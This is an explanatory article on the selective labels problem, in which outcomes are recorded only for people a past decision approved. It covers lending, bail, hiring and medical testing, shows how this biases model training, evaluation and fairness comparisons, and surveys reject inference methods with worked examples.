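# Selective labels: learning from outcomes recorded only for people a past decision approved

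## Why outcomes are recorded only for approved people

Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for cases that an earlier decision approved. In machine learning, a label is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. Banks, courts and employers use records of such outcomes to build statistical models that advise on new decisions, even though earlier decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded.

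A lender has the application form and credit history of everyone who applies for a loan, but it learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this setting. Nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, because there was no loan to repay. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) points out that a lender observes default only if it approved the applicant and the applicant then accepted the terms. The lender therefore also has no repayment outcome for an approved applicant who took a cheaper offer elsewhere.

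In bail cases, a judge decides where a defendant waits for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists the options in American courts: release without conditions, release under conditions such as supervision, money bail, or detention. It also cites a 2019 count by which over 60 percent of the US population lives where courts use statistical risk assessment tools. The court has the current charge and criminal history of every defendant, but it sees misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, only among those who were released. A person in jail has no chance to skip a hearing, so the court can't tell from a detained defendant's record whether detention prevented any misconduct.

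Hiring has the same gap at two stages. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied applications for professional jobs at one Fortune 500 firm. The firm had a résumé for every applicant, but it learned whether someone would win and accept an offer only if it interviewed them, and performance ratings were available for only a small subset of the people it hired. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, the firm received nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months, rejected about 95 percent of them at the résumé screen, and hired about 10 percent of the remainder. That leaves roughly 4,500 people with a known interview result and 450 who were hired.

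Rambachan and colleagues find the same structure in medical testing, child protection, education and tax audits. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that this is awkward because the evaluation data come from the decision system that people want to improve. A proposed model will sometimes approve a person whom the old system rejected. These disagreements are the cases one would most like to check, but they have no recorded outcomes.

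### Four symbols

X stands for the recorded features, the facts about a person that are in the data and available to a model. For a loan applicant these might be income and credit history. D is the decision: 1 for approved, 0 for rejected. Y* is the potential outcome, which means what a person would do if approved, whether or not anyone approved them. In lending, Y* = 1 means that the person would default and Y* = 0 that they would repay. Everybody has a Y*, rejected applicants included. Y is the outcome in the file, and the four fit together in one equation:

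Y = D × Y*

For an approved person D is 1, so Y equals Y* and the file holds the real outcome. For a rejected person D is 0, so Y is 0 whatever the value of Y*. This zero is a placeholder, but it looks identical to the zero of a borrower who repaid in full, so an analyst who reads Y without D will count every rejected applicant as having repaid. Rambachan and colleagues use this notation; Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the same equation with Z in place of D.

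Y*, the outcome if approved, simplifies in two ways. It treats approval as a single condition, though the same person might repay a small, cheap loan and default on a large, expensive one. It also treats applicants as fixed, whereas Valdrighi and colleagues consider populations that change in response to the model, either because applicants adjust their features to get approved or because the loans change their finances. They report that few studies have combined such reactions with selective labels.

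### Three ways for an outcome to be missing

The harm caused by missing outcomes depends on why they are missing. Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds, a classification that the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* traces to Rubin (1976). *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) applies it to credit.

Outcomes are missing completely at random if everyone has the same chance of approval, so that P(D = 1 | X, Y*) = P(D = 1). A lender that approved applicants by lottery would produce such data. Its borrowers would be a random sample of its applicants, so their default rate would be a good estimate of the rate for all applicants. Lenders do not normally approve loans at random, so Kozodoi and colleagues set this case aside for ordinary credit scoring, although they did obtain one set of randomly approved loans to test their methods on.

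Outcomes are missing at random if approval depends on the recorded features and on nothing else that bears on repayment: P(D = 1 | X, Y*) = P(D = 1 | X). Equivalently, approved and rejected people with the same recorded features have the same chance of each outcome. Despite the similar name, this condition is much weaker than missing completely at random. The standard lending example is a fully automated scorecard, a formula that turns X into a risk score and approves everyone on the right side of a cutoff. Applicants with the same recorded features get the same decision, so the decision adds no information about them beyond those features. Kozodoi and colleagues add that a lender may change its scorecard over the years and still satisfy the condition, provided it has documented every change and knows the full approval policy.

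Suppose a loan officer makes the final decision. The scorecard recommends approval, but the officer interviews the applicant, gathers that their employer is about to close, and declines without recording the reason. Outcomes are then missing not at random, meaning that approval and repayment are related even among people with the same X, so P(D = 1 | X, Y*) differs from P(D = 1 | X). In causal inference, the officer's unrecorded information is called an unobserved confounder because it influenced the decision and also bears on the outcome.

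Even without an interview, a lender's decisions can depend on information that its model lacks. Kozodoi and colleagues mention lenders that manually reject applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt, when the scorecard has passed them and does not include the judgment as a feature. They also note that a lender may have to stop using a feature because of a new privacy rule or a change of data supplier. Its old decisions then depend on something the new model doesn't include, so outcomes that were missing at random when the lender made those decisions no longer are for anyone who analyses them without that feature.

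A lender can't tell from its records alone whether outcomes are missing at random. That assumption is about how rejected people with a given X would have behaved, and the records contain no outcomes for rejected people. Kozodoi and colleagues therefore test their methods both when outcomes are missing at random and when they are not. An analyst who knows how the institution actually made its decisions can judge this better than one who has only the records.

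### Overlap

A further condition, overlap, concerns whether the data contain anybody comparable. It holds if every kind of person, as described by the recorded features, had some chance of approval. Rambachan and colleagues assume a strict version, in which P(D = 1 | X = x) is at least some fixed δ > 0 for every x. A large lender that approves one in fifty applicants with a given profile will eventually accumulate some repayment histories for that profile, but a lender that approves none of them never will.

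An automated scorecard bases decisions only on recorded features, but applicants below its cutoff have no chance of approval. The lender therefore has no evidence about low scorers and can only extend the pattern it finds among high scorers, hoping that it continues. Loan officers create the opposite problem. They make exceptions and disagree with each other, so some applicants with poor files do get loans, but the exceptions probably reflect things the file leaves out. Lenders therefore tend to have either decisions based only on recorded features or some chance of approval for every kind of applicant, but not both. Liu, Molinari and Velez need both conditions for their results that determine a single value for performance under any measure of error.

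A lack of overlap between approved and rejected cases may be part of why selective labels are harder to handle than they look. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail in this setting, even if the experts used no unrecorded information. When experts reliably reject the same kind of case, the data contain no outcomes for such cases that could be reweighted.

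### Missing outcomes and wrong ones

A missing outcome is a different problem from a wrongly recorded one, which measures something other than what the decision-maker cares about, and the two need different remedies. The usual example of a wrongly recorded outcome is rearrest, which *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) classes as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome of interest. Police never learn of some offences and sometimes arrest people who committed none. If a court released every defendant, no outcomes would be missing, but rearrest would still mismeasure offending. The hiring data have a similar problem, because a job offer after an interview reflects the interviewers' tastes as well as the applicant's ability.

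People often fill in missing outcomes with substitutes that measure something else. A lender can look up whether a rejected applicant defaulted on some other credit product, which Rambachan and colleagues include among the ways to handle missing outcomes, but that record describes a different loan. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) used a similar substitute in cardiology in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. Doctors confirm certain heart conditions only in patients they send for an invasive test, so for untested patients the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days, which they noted are an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis.

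### Older names for the problem

People in several fields encountered selective labels long before machine learning researchers did. In the credit industry, estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid is called "reject inference". Econometricians have written about similar difficulties for decades under the name "sample selection". Liu, Molinari and Velez cite as examples Heckman (1979), who modelled the selection and the outcome together, and Manski (1989). In medicine, the problem is called "verification bias", which Schubert and colleagues trace to Begg and Greenes (1983). Estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for further examination.

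*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced the term "selective labels." It uses bail to explain why it is hard to find out whether a model would decide better than a judge, and it focuses on the problem of unrecorded information. The paper also introduced contraction, a method that tests a model against human decision-makers of differing leniency.

### A lender with 1,000 applicants

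Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and records one feature for each, whether the applicant's credit record is strong or weak. A loan officer meets every applicant and decides whether to approve the loan. The figures are invented, and no real lender could fill in the last column.

| Credit record | Applicants | Approved | Approved who default | Rejected | Rejected who would have defaulted |
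|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 600 | 540 | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Weak | 400 | 100 | 20 | 300 | 140 |
| All | 1,000 | 640 | 65 | 360 | 155 |

The lender sees 65 defaults in 640 loans, or about 10 percent. If it had lent to all 1,000 applicants, it would have seen another 155 defaults, for a total of 220 and a true default rate of 22 percent. Part of the difference arises because the officer turned down most of the weak applicants, which the lender can see in its own files.

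The lender records outcomes only for the applicants it approves. Among applicants with strong credit records, 8 percent of those approved default (45 of 540), while 25 percent of those rejected (15 of 60) would have defaulted if approved. Among applicants with weak records, the figures are 20 percent and 47 percent. Within each group, the officer has sorted people by something the credit record doesn't capture, so the rejected applicants' outcomes are missing not at random. If they had been missing at random, the 60 rejected applicants with strong records would have defaulted at the same rate as the approved ones, which is 5 people instead of 15.

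Overlap, however, holds comfortably. The officer approved 90 percent of strong applicants and 25 percent of weak ones, so the lender has repayment histories for both kinds. It has 100 histories for weak applicants, but these may not represent weak applicants as a whole, because the officer chose them partly on impressions. The example assumes that those impressions help predict repayment. If the officer had rejected people on a whim, the approvals in the file would be much the same, but the last column would be very different.

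There are four main views on what the lender should do about its 360 missing outcomes. The first is to infer them from the applicants it approved, adjusting if necessary for rejected people being riskier, as Kozodoi and colleagues do in their work on reject inference. The second is to compare lenient and strict decision-makers, because officers with different rules reveal outcomes for different people (*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, 2023). The third, from Rambachan and colleagues, is to report a range from the lowest to the highest default rate that the lender's data and stated assumptions allow. The fourth, which Li and colleagues apply to hiring, is to approve some of the people one usually rejects and see what happens.

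## How missing outcomes mislead training and performance measurement

People disagree about what to do with the lender's 360 missing outcomes, but they mostly agree about the problems these cause. A model trained on approved cases may learn the wrong risks, and testing a model on approved cases will usually give a wrong estimate of how good it is. These problems don't always occur together, since a lender can train a sound model on its loans and still measure its accuracy badly.

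### When training on approved cases works

The lender wants to know P(Y* = 1 | X), the chance that an applicant with given recorded features would default if approved. From its records, it can estimate P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the default rate among borrowers with those features. The two are equal if outcomes are missing at random, and if overlap also holds, there are borrowers to learn from at every value of X. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, rely on both conditions, which are standard in causal inference.

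The form of the model matters too. Logistic regression, for example, adds up the features with a weight on each and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Statisticians call a model well specified if some setting of its weights gives the true probabilities. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that a wide range of well-specified models need no correction for selection, provided that the relation between X and the outcome is the same in the selected sample as in the target population. The analyst fits the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable, and no other method does better by more than a constant factor. The excess error shrinks in proportion to

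Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of recorded outcomes. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely outcomes from the selected sample and from the target population would determine the weights. If a lender's borrowers nearly all have high incomes while its applicants do not, the numerator is large and the lender needs more loans to reach a given accuracy. But more loans are all it needs.

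The proof holds however much rarer a kind of person is among borrowers than among applicants. So a lender with the right formula needs little overlap between the two groups, because the pattern among high scorers continues below the cutoff. But it is hard to know whether the formula is right below the cutoff, where nobody has ever had a loan.

### What goes wrong in training

Suppose a credit score sorts applicants into three evenly spaced bands of 1,000 people, in which 5, 10 and 30 percent would default if given a loan. The lender approves 90 percent of the top two bands and 5 percent of the bottom band, choosing at random within each band, so outcomes are missing at random and overlap holds. The lender then fits a straight line to the default rates on its loans, although the true rates do not lie on a straight line. Because 1,800 of the 1,850 loans are in the top two bands, they largely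 determine the fit, and the line predicts a default rate of 18 percent for the bottom band instead of 30.

The usual fix is to weight each loan by the inverse of its chance of approval, so that the 50 loans in the bottom band count as 1,000. This raises the estimate for that band to 27.5 percent, but moves the estimate for the middle band from 11 percent to 15, further from the true 10. A straight line can't fit all three bands, and the weights only determine where it fits best. Ge and colleagues show that plain maximum likelihood stops being optimal when the model is misspecified, and that a weighted version is optimal in certain worst cases if the weights stay bounded. They also argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be roughly well specified.

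A flexible model doesn't help much where nobody was approved. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds in which a lender accepted applicants below a risk cutoff, recorded their repayments and retrained its scorecard. The scorecard used every feature that mattered, so outcomes were missing at random. Yet no accepted applicant had a value between −3 and 1 on one feature, the range with the most applicants. The scorecard was an ensemble of decision trees, a flexible type of model that cannot extrapolate beyond the feature values in its training data, and its risk scores were too optimistic. The default rate among the borrowers it chose was on average 6 percentage points higher than among those chosen by a model trained on everyone's outcomes.

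Unrecorded information causes a different kind of harm, which neither a better formula nor more data removes. In the example of the lender with 1,000 applicants, a model trained on the loans would estimate default rates of 8 percent for people with strong credit records and 20 percent for people with weak ones. With rejected applicants included, the true rates are 10 and 40 percent. Reweighting the loans to match the mix of strong and weak records among applicants only raises the estimated overall default rate from 10 percent to 13, while the true rate is 22. The weights correct for the officer's preference for strong records, because credit records are in the file, but they can't correct for what the officer noticed in the interview and didn't record.

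### What a test on approved cases measures

A test result is an average over the people tested, so it depends on who they are. An unweighted average over borrowers measures performance on borrowers rather than all applicants, even when outcomes are missing at random and the model's risk estimates are correct. In the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on accepted applicants made the scorecard appear to produce a default rate of about 1.4 percent among the people it would approve. On a representative sample of applicants, the rate was about 21 percent.

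To see how the usual performance measures behave, suppose the lender's model rates those of its 1,000 applicants with weak credit records as risky and those with strong records as safe.

| Measure | Tested on the 640 approved | True value for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters rated safe | 69% | 27% |
| Repayers rated risky | 14% | 31% |
| Default rate among those rated risky | 20% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.58 | 0.71 |

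The test understates how well the model catches defaulters and overstates how well it avoids flagging people who would repay. The third row concerns calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates. A model that had learned a default rate of 20 percent for applicants with weak records would look perfectly calibrated on the approved applicants, even though its estimate is half the true rate.

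AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is lower among the approved applicants here because the officer rejected three quarters of the applicants with weak records. Those who remain have more similar credit records, which makes it harder to use the records to rank defaulters above repayers.

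This narrowing of the range doesn't affect all models equally. Fertility clinics, for example, learn whether an embryo leads to a pregnancy only if they transfer it. In *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, Kragh and Karstoft (2021) simulated two models that each had an AUC of 0.76 over all embryos. When they kept only the embryos that model 1 had selected, model 1's AUC fell to 0.59. Model 2's fell to 0.74 if the two models' scores were weakly correlated and to 0.66 if they were more closely correlated. Selection had removed most of the variation in model 1's scores but much less of the variation in model 2's. A bank that compares its current scorecard with a vendor's new one on loans the current one approved may likewise underrate its own scorecard and pay for an improvement that doesn't exist.

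Tests on approved cases can overstate AUC as well as understate it. In a lending experiment by Coston and colleagues, tests on funded applicants overstated AUC for several models, including the ones trained only on funded applicants. An analyst therefore can't correct the error by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

Models with similar AUC can also make quite different predictions for the cases with missing outcomes. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal complication had intervened. Three to five experts gave opinions on each of these patients' chances of recovery.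 Models with similar AUC on the remaining patients differed substantially in their Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, and in the chances of recovery they gave to the 1,429. The experts' opinions are not outcomes, so the study can't establish which model was right about those patients. But it does show that a hospital choosing a model by AUC on known outcomes would overlook substantial disagreements about more than half the cohort.

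### Stricter models and more lenient ones

The lender can check some proposals against recorded outcomes without making any assumptions. Suppose it keeps its loan officer and adds a rule that also turns down everyone with a weak credit record. The 540 loans it would still make are all loans it has already made, so it can count the defaults among them, which number 45. But if it wants to lend to some of the 300 applicants with weak records whom the officer rejected, it can't check that proposal the same way, because it has no outcomes for any of them.

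When a model would detain defendants whom a judge released, the court can likewise look up how they behaved, but it has no such record for defendants whom the judge detained and the model would release. Contraction, the method introduced by Lakkaraju and colleagues, therefore starts with the people approved by the most lenient decision-maker and only removes people from that group.

"Stricter" has to mean that the new rule approves a subset of the people already approved. A lower acceptance rate is not enough. If the lender replaced its officer with a rule that approves every applicant with a strong record, it would make 600 loans instead of 640, but 60 of them would go to people the officer had rejected. The number of defaults could be anything from 45 to 105. (In the example it is 60, which no real lender could know.)

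Past records can't test proposals to use a model to widen access to credit or reduce jail populations, because they lack outcomes for the people who were refused loans or kept in jail. Lenders' experience is also lopsided, since they eventually learn which of their loans went bad but never learn which of the applicants they refused would have repaid.

### Retraining on the cases a model approved

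Most lenders update their models as repayments come in, so each model's approvals determine whose outcomes will train the next one. Hospitals can create the same loop even with a model first trained on complete data. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) describes three models that predict the results of laboratory tests, so that doctors can skip tests they don't need. A skipped test has no result. When the researchers simulated the models in use, the accuracy a hospital would observe differed from the actual accuracy.

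Repeated retraining can make the errors worse instead of gradually correcting them, as a small example from Valdrighi and colleagues shows. In their example, the label 1 means that a person repays, the reverse of the convention for Y* in the lender's file. Of the applicants, 90 percent have x = −1 and 10 percent have x = 1, and all of them would repay. The model has one parameter, θ, which lies between 0 and some maximum B. It gives each applicant the score θx, approves anyone who scores at least 0, and converts the score to a probability of repayment with the logistic function σ(θx) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). Training picks the θ with the lowest log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened.

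With everyone's outcomes, the average loss is

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this expression is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 when θ is 0 or more, the slope is positive throughout that range, and the best choice is θ = 0. Every applicant then scores 0 and gets a loan.

If the lender starts from any θ above 0, applicants with x = −1 score below 0, so it rejects them and records outcomes only for x = 1. The average loss on those outcomes is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining raises θ to B, the allowed value farthest from the right answer. If B is 5, the model's predictions are excellent for the people it approves, but it gives the other 90 percent of applicants a 0.7 percent chance of repaying, when all of them would. Retraining again changes nothing, because the new model approves the same people as the old one.

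The example was constructed as a worst case. The model has no constant term, so it can't give both kinds of applicant a high probability, and there is no overlap. The example proves that the error has no useful upper limit in general, but it doesn't show how large the error is for a typical lender. Even so, the error arises without any unrecorded information and without applicants changing their behaviour in response to the model.

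The remedy proposed by Valdrighi and colleagues is to train on rejected applicants as well, assuming the worst about them within limits. For each rejected person the lender states a lowest and a highest plausible probability of repayment, l and u. If ℓ₀ is the model's loss when the person defaults and Δ is the change in that loss when they repay instead, the expected loss at probability p is ℓ₀ + pΔ. This is a straight line in p, so it is greatest at l or at u. The training procedure uses a smooth version that always lies slightly above the greater of the two:

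ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

Training uses the ordinary loss for approved applicants. For logistic regression, one round of this training produces a model whose distance from the one trained on full outcomes is at most a constant times the average of u − l over all applicants, counting approved ones as zero. A lender can therefore tighten the guarantee by rejecting fewer people or by knowing more about the people it rejects. Over many rounds, the model also stays within a bounded distance of the one that retraining on full outcomes would converge to, although the researchers do not prove that their own procedure converges.

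To obtain l and u, they assume that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, differing by at most a constant L for each unit of distance between their features. They tested the method in a simulated lending market built from credit score data, with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each and scores that changed in response to the lending. The average gap between l and u fell to about 0.08. The resulting model performed similarly to one trained on everyone's outcomes, and its parameters ended at a distance of 0.212 from that model's, closer than those of any rival. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did no better than training on accepted applicants alone.

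The researchers gave the simulated lender the true value of L, which a real lender would not know. A lender that uses a strict cutoff cannot estimate L from its accepted applicants alone. Using the wrong value did little damage here. With L set 50 percent too high, the distance rose to 0.282. With L set 50 percent too low, it fell to 0.159, although the guarantee no longer strictly applied. In a separate test, the researchers estimated L from a small group of applicants accepted at random. This supplies the missing information, but a real lender would have to accept some applicants it would otherwise reject.

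Less cautious ways of filling in outcomes may not break the loop. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) cites work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which reject inference, applied over a cycle of retraining, could raise accuracy while recall collapsed. Recall is the share of the target cases that a model finds.

### Comparisons between groups

Lenders and regulators often compare a model's results for different groups, such as people from richer and poorer districts. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. Suppose two groups each contain 500 people who would repay, and the lender approves 400 of them (80 percent) in one group and 200 (40 percent) in the other. An analyst who has only the approved cases would calculate an approval rate of 100 percent in both groups. The measured gap is therefore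 zero, and it would be zero whatever the lender had done. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. They also prove that, for two other fairness measures, a gap of zero among approved people doesn't guarantee a gap of zero overall.

Predicting the missing outcomes creates a subtler error. If the analyst compares the groups' repayment rates after filling in predictions for rejected people, then

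measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

where r is a group's rejection rate and ε is the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among its rejected members. Let the predictions be 10 points too high in both groups. If the lender rejects 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, the error adds 6 points to the first group's rate and 2 points to the second's, and a difference of 4 points appears from nowhere. Predictions that are equally wrong for everyone still distort the comparison when rejection rates differ.

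In an earlier experiment, Coston and colleagues measured the distortion using 7,414 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019, of which 44.9 percent led to loans. Applicants from disadvantaged areas made up 21.7 percent of applications and 19.7 percent of loans. Since nobody knew whether applicants who received no loan would have repaid one, the researchers estimated approval and default probabilities from part of the data and used these to generate artificial decisions and outcomes for everyone. They then compared the average predicted risk of applicants from disadvantaged areas with that of other applicants. Tests on funded applicants understated the gap for every method they tried. Selection hid part of the disparity even though the artificial decisions depended only on recorded features.

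The long-run effect of missing outcomes on fairness depends on the setting. In a lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, three algorithms designed to be fair using only data on accepted applicants left gaps in equality of opportunity of 0.30 to 0.41, compared with 0.38 for an algorithm designed without regard to fairness. The researchers' own method, which predicts missing outcomes and also approves more uncertain applicants, reduced the gap to 0.03, compared with 0.05 for an algorithm with access to every outcome. Their method's profit was about 60 percent lower than that of the algorithm designed without regard to fairness. In their simulation of school admissions, which used a different fairness measure, the method made a much smaller improvement, with a gap of 0.12 compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for the algorithms that used only data on accepted students.

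Liu and colleagues find that when other information is unrecorded too, the data give only a range for the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

### Heart attacks and the patients nobody tested

So far the distortions have mostly come from simulations or partly artificial data, but Schubert and colleagues found a severe one in hospital records. Emergency doctors use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. To confirm the diagnosis, they pass a catheter into the coronary arteries, but they do this for few patients. The researchers' data from one American hospital covered 2,437 emergency visits that led to catheterisation and 65,854 in which the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

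Researchers trained three existing ECG models to predict which catheterised patients would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, for whom the outcome was a major cardiac event within 30 days, the AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and here it means that untested patients who went on to have a cardiac event tended to get lower risk scores than those who did not.

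Some forms of the disease, notably unstable angina, may leave no trace on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG will usually get a catheter only if something else worries the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Disease is therefore common among catheterised patients with normal ECGs, and a model given only the ECG can learn to associate a normal one with higher risk. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease undetectable by ECG among tested patients with a given ECG equal the odds among all patients with that ECG multiplied by a/b, where a is the chance that a doctor tests such a patient if the disease is present and b is the chance if it is absent.

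In the researchers' simulation, the settings with the most selective testing made a/b about 6 for the most normal-looking ECG and exactly 1 for the most alarming one. Among untested patients, the odds for the normal-looking ECG dropped to about a fifth of their ordinary level, so the pattern the model had learned was reversed. With 70 percent of disease undetectable, the model's AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38, even though its risk estimates for tested patients were exactly right. The reversal required both selective testing and undetectable disease.

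A weakness of the hospital comparison is that the outcome changes along with the patients, from a stent or bypass in one group to a cardiac event in the other. A further experiment largely resolves this. The researchers trained separate models for different forms of the disease on ECGs from a Chinese hospital where every patient had undergone catheterisation, then applied them all to the same untested American patients, using the same outcome. Models for three types of heart attack, including the types that show most clearly on an ECG, had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina had an AUC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3 percent had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7 percent among the tenth it scored highest. A model for all forms combined had an AUC of 0.517, barely better than chance, because it gave high scores both to patients with visible damage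 and to patients with reassuring ECGs.

The researchers also tried to correct the simulated model by weighting tested patients to resemble untested ones. Weights based on the ECG alone left the ranking reversed, but using each patient's true chance of being tested, which also depended on clinical signs not given to the model, corrected it. A hospital could compute those weights only if it had recorded what its doctors were reacting to.

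## The case for inferring rejected applicants' outcomes

A lender that trains its model only on the loans it made leaves most of its files unused. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses a sample of 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications from 2012 at LendingClub, an American online lender. The company still had the rejected applicants' requested loan amounts, debts relative to income, years in work, states and usually credit scores. Reject inference lets a lender use such records to train its model on all applicants.

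The credit bureau Experian, which sells data and scores to lenders, sets out the commercial case in *Reject Inference and Underwriting*. A lender gets a fuller picture of risk and may find good customers among the people it used to turn down. Inference is also cheap, because it takes some of an analyst's time but produces no bad loans. To observe the missing outcomes directly, a lender would have to lend to a random sample of applicants, including high-risk ones, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) describes as very costly.

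### The standard methods

The simplest method is extrapolation, in which the lender fits a model to its borrowers and applies it to the applicants it rejected. *AI-BAAM* (2025) did this with a scorecard for small businesses in Malaysia, which rated 256 of 264 rejected applicants as high risk, 8 as medium and none as low. The paper concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. That conclusion has some support, since the rejected firms had features associated with default among borrowers, but none of the 264 got the loan, so nobody knows how many would have defaulted.

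Extrapolation assumes that outcomes are missing at random. It also assumes that the pattern among borrowers continues where the lender approved nobody. That is a strong assumption at LendingClub, because 46 percent of the 2012 applications in *Hidden Tails* had credit scores below 660 and none of those became loans.

Some lenders then add the rejected applicants to the training data, with predicted probabilities in place of outcomes, and fit the model again. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues proved in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (2021) that for logistic regression this returns the model the lender started with. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, a model trained on the loans predicts a default rate of 20 percent for people with weak credit records. The 300 rejected applicants with weak records therefore add 60 predicted defaults to the 20 recorded ones, which makes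 80 out of 400, so the rate is still 20 percent. Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, a large European lender, had an in-house method called Twins that combined a model of default with a model of approval. This method also turned out to be equivalent to the original model.

A lender can instead label rejected applicants by a score cutoff, counting those with predicted risk above it as defaulters and the rest as repayers. This does change the model, usually for the worse. Default is rare in most loan books, so a cutoff of 50 percent labels nearly every rejected applicant a repayer, including all 360 in the example. The default rate for weak records then falls to 5 percent (20 of 400) and the rate for strong records to 7.5 percent (45 of 600), so the retrained model ranks weak applicants as the safer group. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that the bias remains however many loans the lender has, even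 when outcomes are missing at random. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues try to limit such errors with a self-learning method that labels only the rejected applicants whose outcomes can be predicted with the most confidence.

Reweighting leaves the rejected applicants unlabelled and weights each loan by the inverse of its chance of approval, 1 / P(D = 1 | X). Banasik and Crook (2017), in *Lean Models and Reject Inference*, call it probably the most widely used technique. In the example, the officer approved 540 of 600 applicants with strong records and 100 of 400 with weak records, so each borrower with a strong record gets a weight of 1.11 and each with a weak record gets a weight of 4. The 45 defaults among strong borrowers then count as 50, and the 20 among weak borrowers count as 80. The total is 130, which is the 13 percent given earlier and 90 defaults short of the true figure. Each approved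 applicant with a weak record also represents three whom the officer turned down for reasons that aren't in the file.

Reweighting also needs overlap between approved and rejected applicants, which can be thin in practice. *The price of a weak shadow variable* examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 63.4 percent of its existing customers but only 6.5 percent of new ones. The largest weight was 307, so one borrower represented 307 applicants. Because the weights were so uneven, the bank's 4,000 loans carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Dropping the new customers would cut the largest weight to 50, but they are the people a lender most wants to know about. If a lender follows a known scorecard without exceptions, there is no overlap and reweighting cannot work.

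Parceling allows for rejected applicants being riskier than approved ones with the same recorded information. The lender sorts everyone into score bands, often ten, and multiplies the default rate its model predicts in each band by an assumed uplift. It assigns outcomes to the band's rejected applicants at this higher rate, then retrains the model. Ehrhardt and colleagues call the uplift a "prudence factor" and used 1.15, which they describe as common in-house practice. In the example, a factor of 1.15 gives an overall default rate of 14 percent, a factor of 2 gives 19.5 percent and a factor of 3 gives 26 percent. The correct factors would be 3 for applicants with strong records and about 2.3 for those with weak ones.

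A lender can't estimate this factor from its own data or test it afterwards, so its value rests on a belief about how well the loan officers choose whom to reject. The adjustment can even go in the wrong direction, as Ehrhardt and colleagues point out, because the people without loans include approved applicants who took a better offer elsewhere.

Finally, a lender can look up how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. Unlike the other methods, this uses real outcomes, but it assumes that how someone repaid a different loan shows how they would have repaid this one. It also covers only the rejected applicants whom another lender approved, and that lender may have seen something reassuring in them. Ehrhardt and colleagues recommend training only on borrowers unless the lender has substantial information of this kind or knows a good deal about how it made its decisions. They note that credit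 bureau data on rejected applicants aren't available in France.

For the 1,000 applicants, the methods that use only the lender's own files give these default rates:

| Method | Strong records | Weak records | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 8.3% | 20.0% | 13.0% |
| Reweighting | 8.3% | 20.0% | 13.0% |
| Score cutoff at 50% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Score cutoff at 15% | 7.5% | 80.0% | 36.5% |
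| Parceling, factor 1.15 | 8.5% | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Parceling, factor 2 | 9.2% | 35.0% | 19.5% |
| True rate | 10.0% | 40.0% | 22.0% |

### Heckman's two equations

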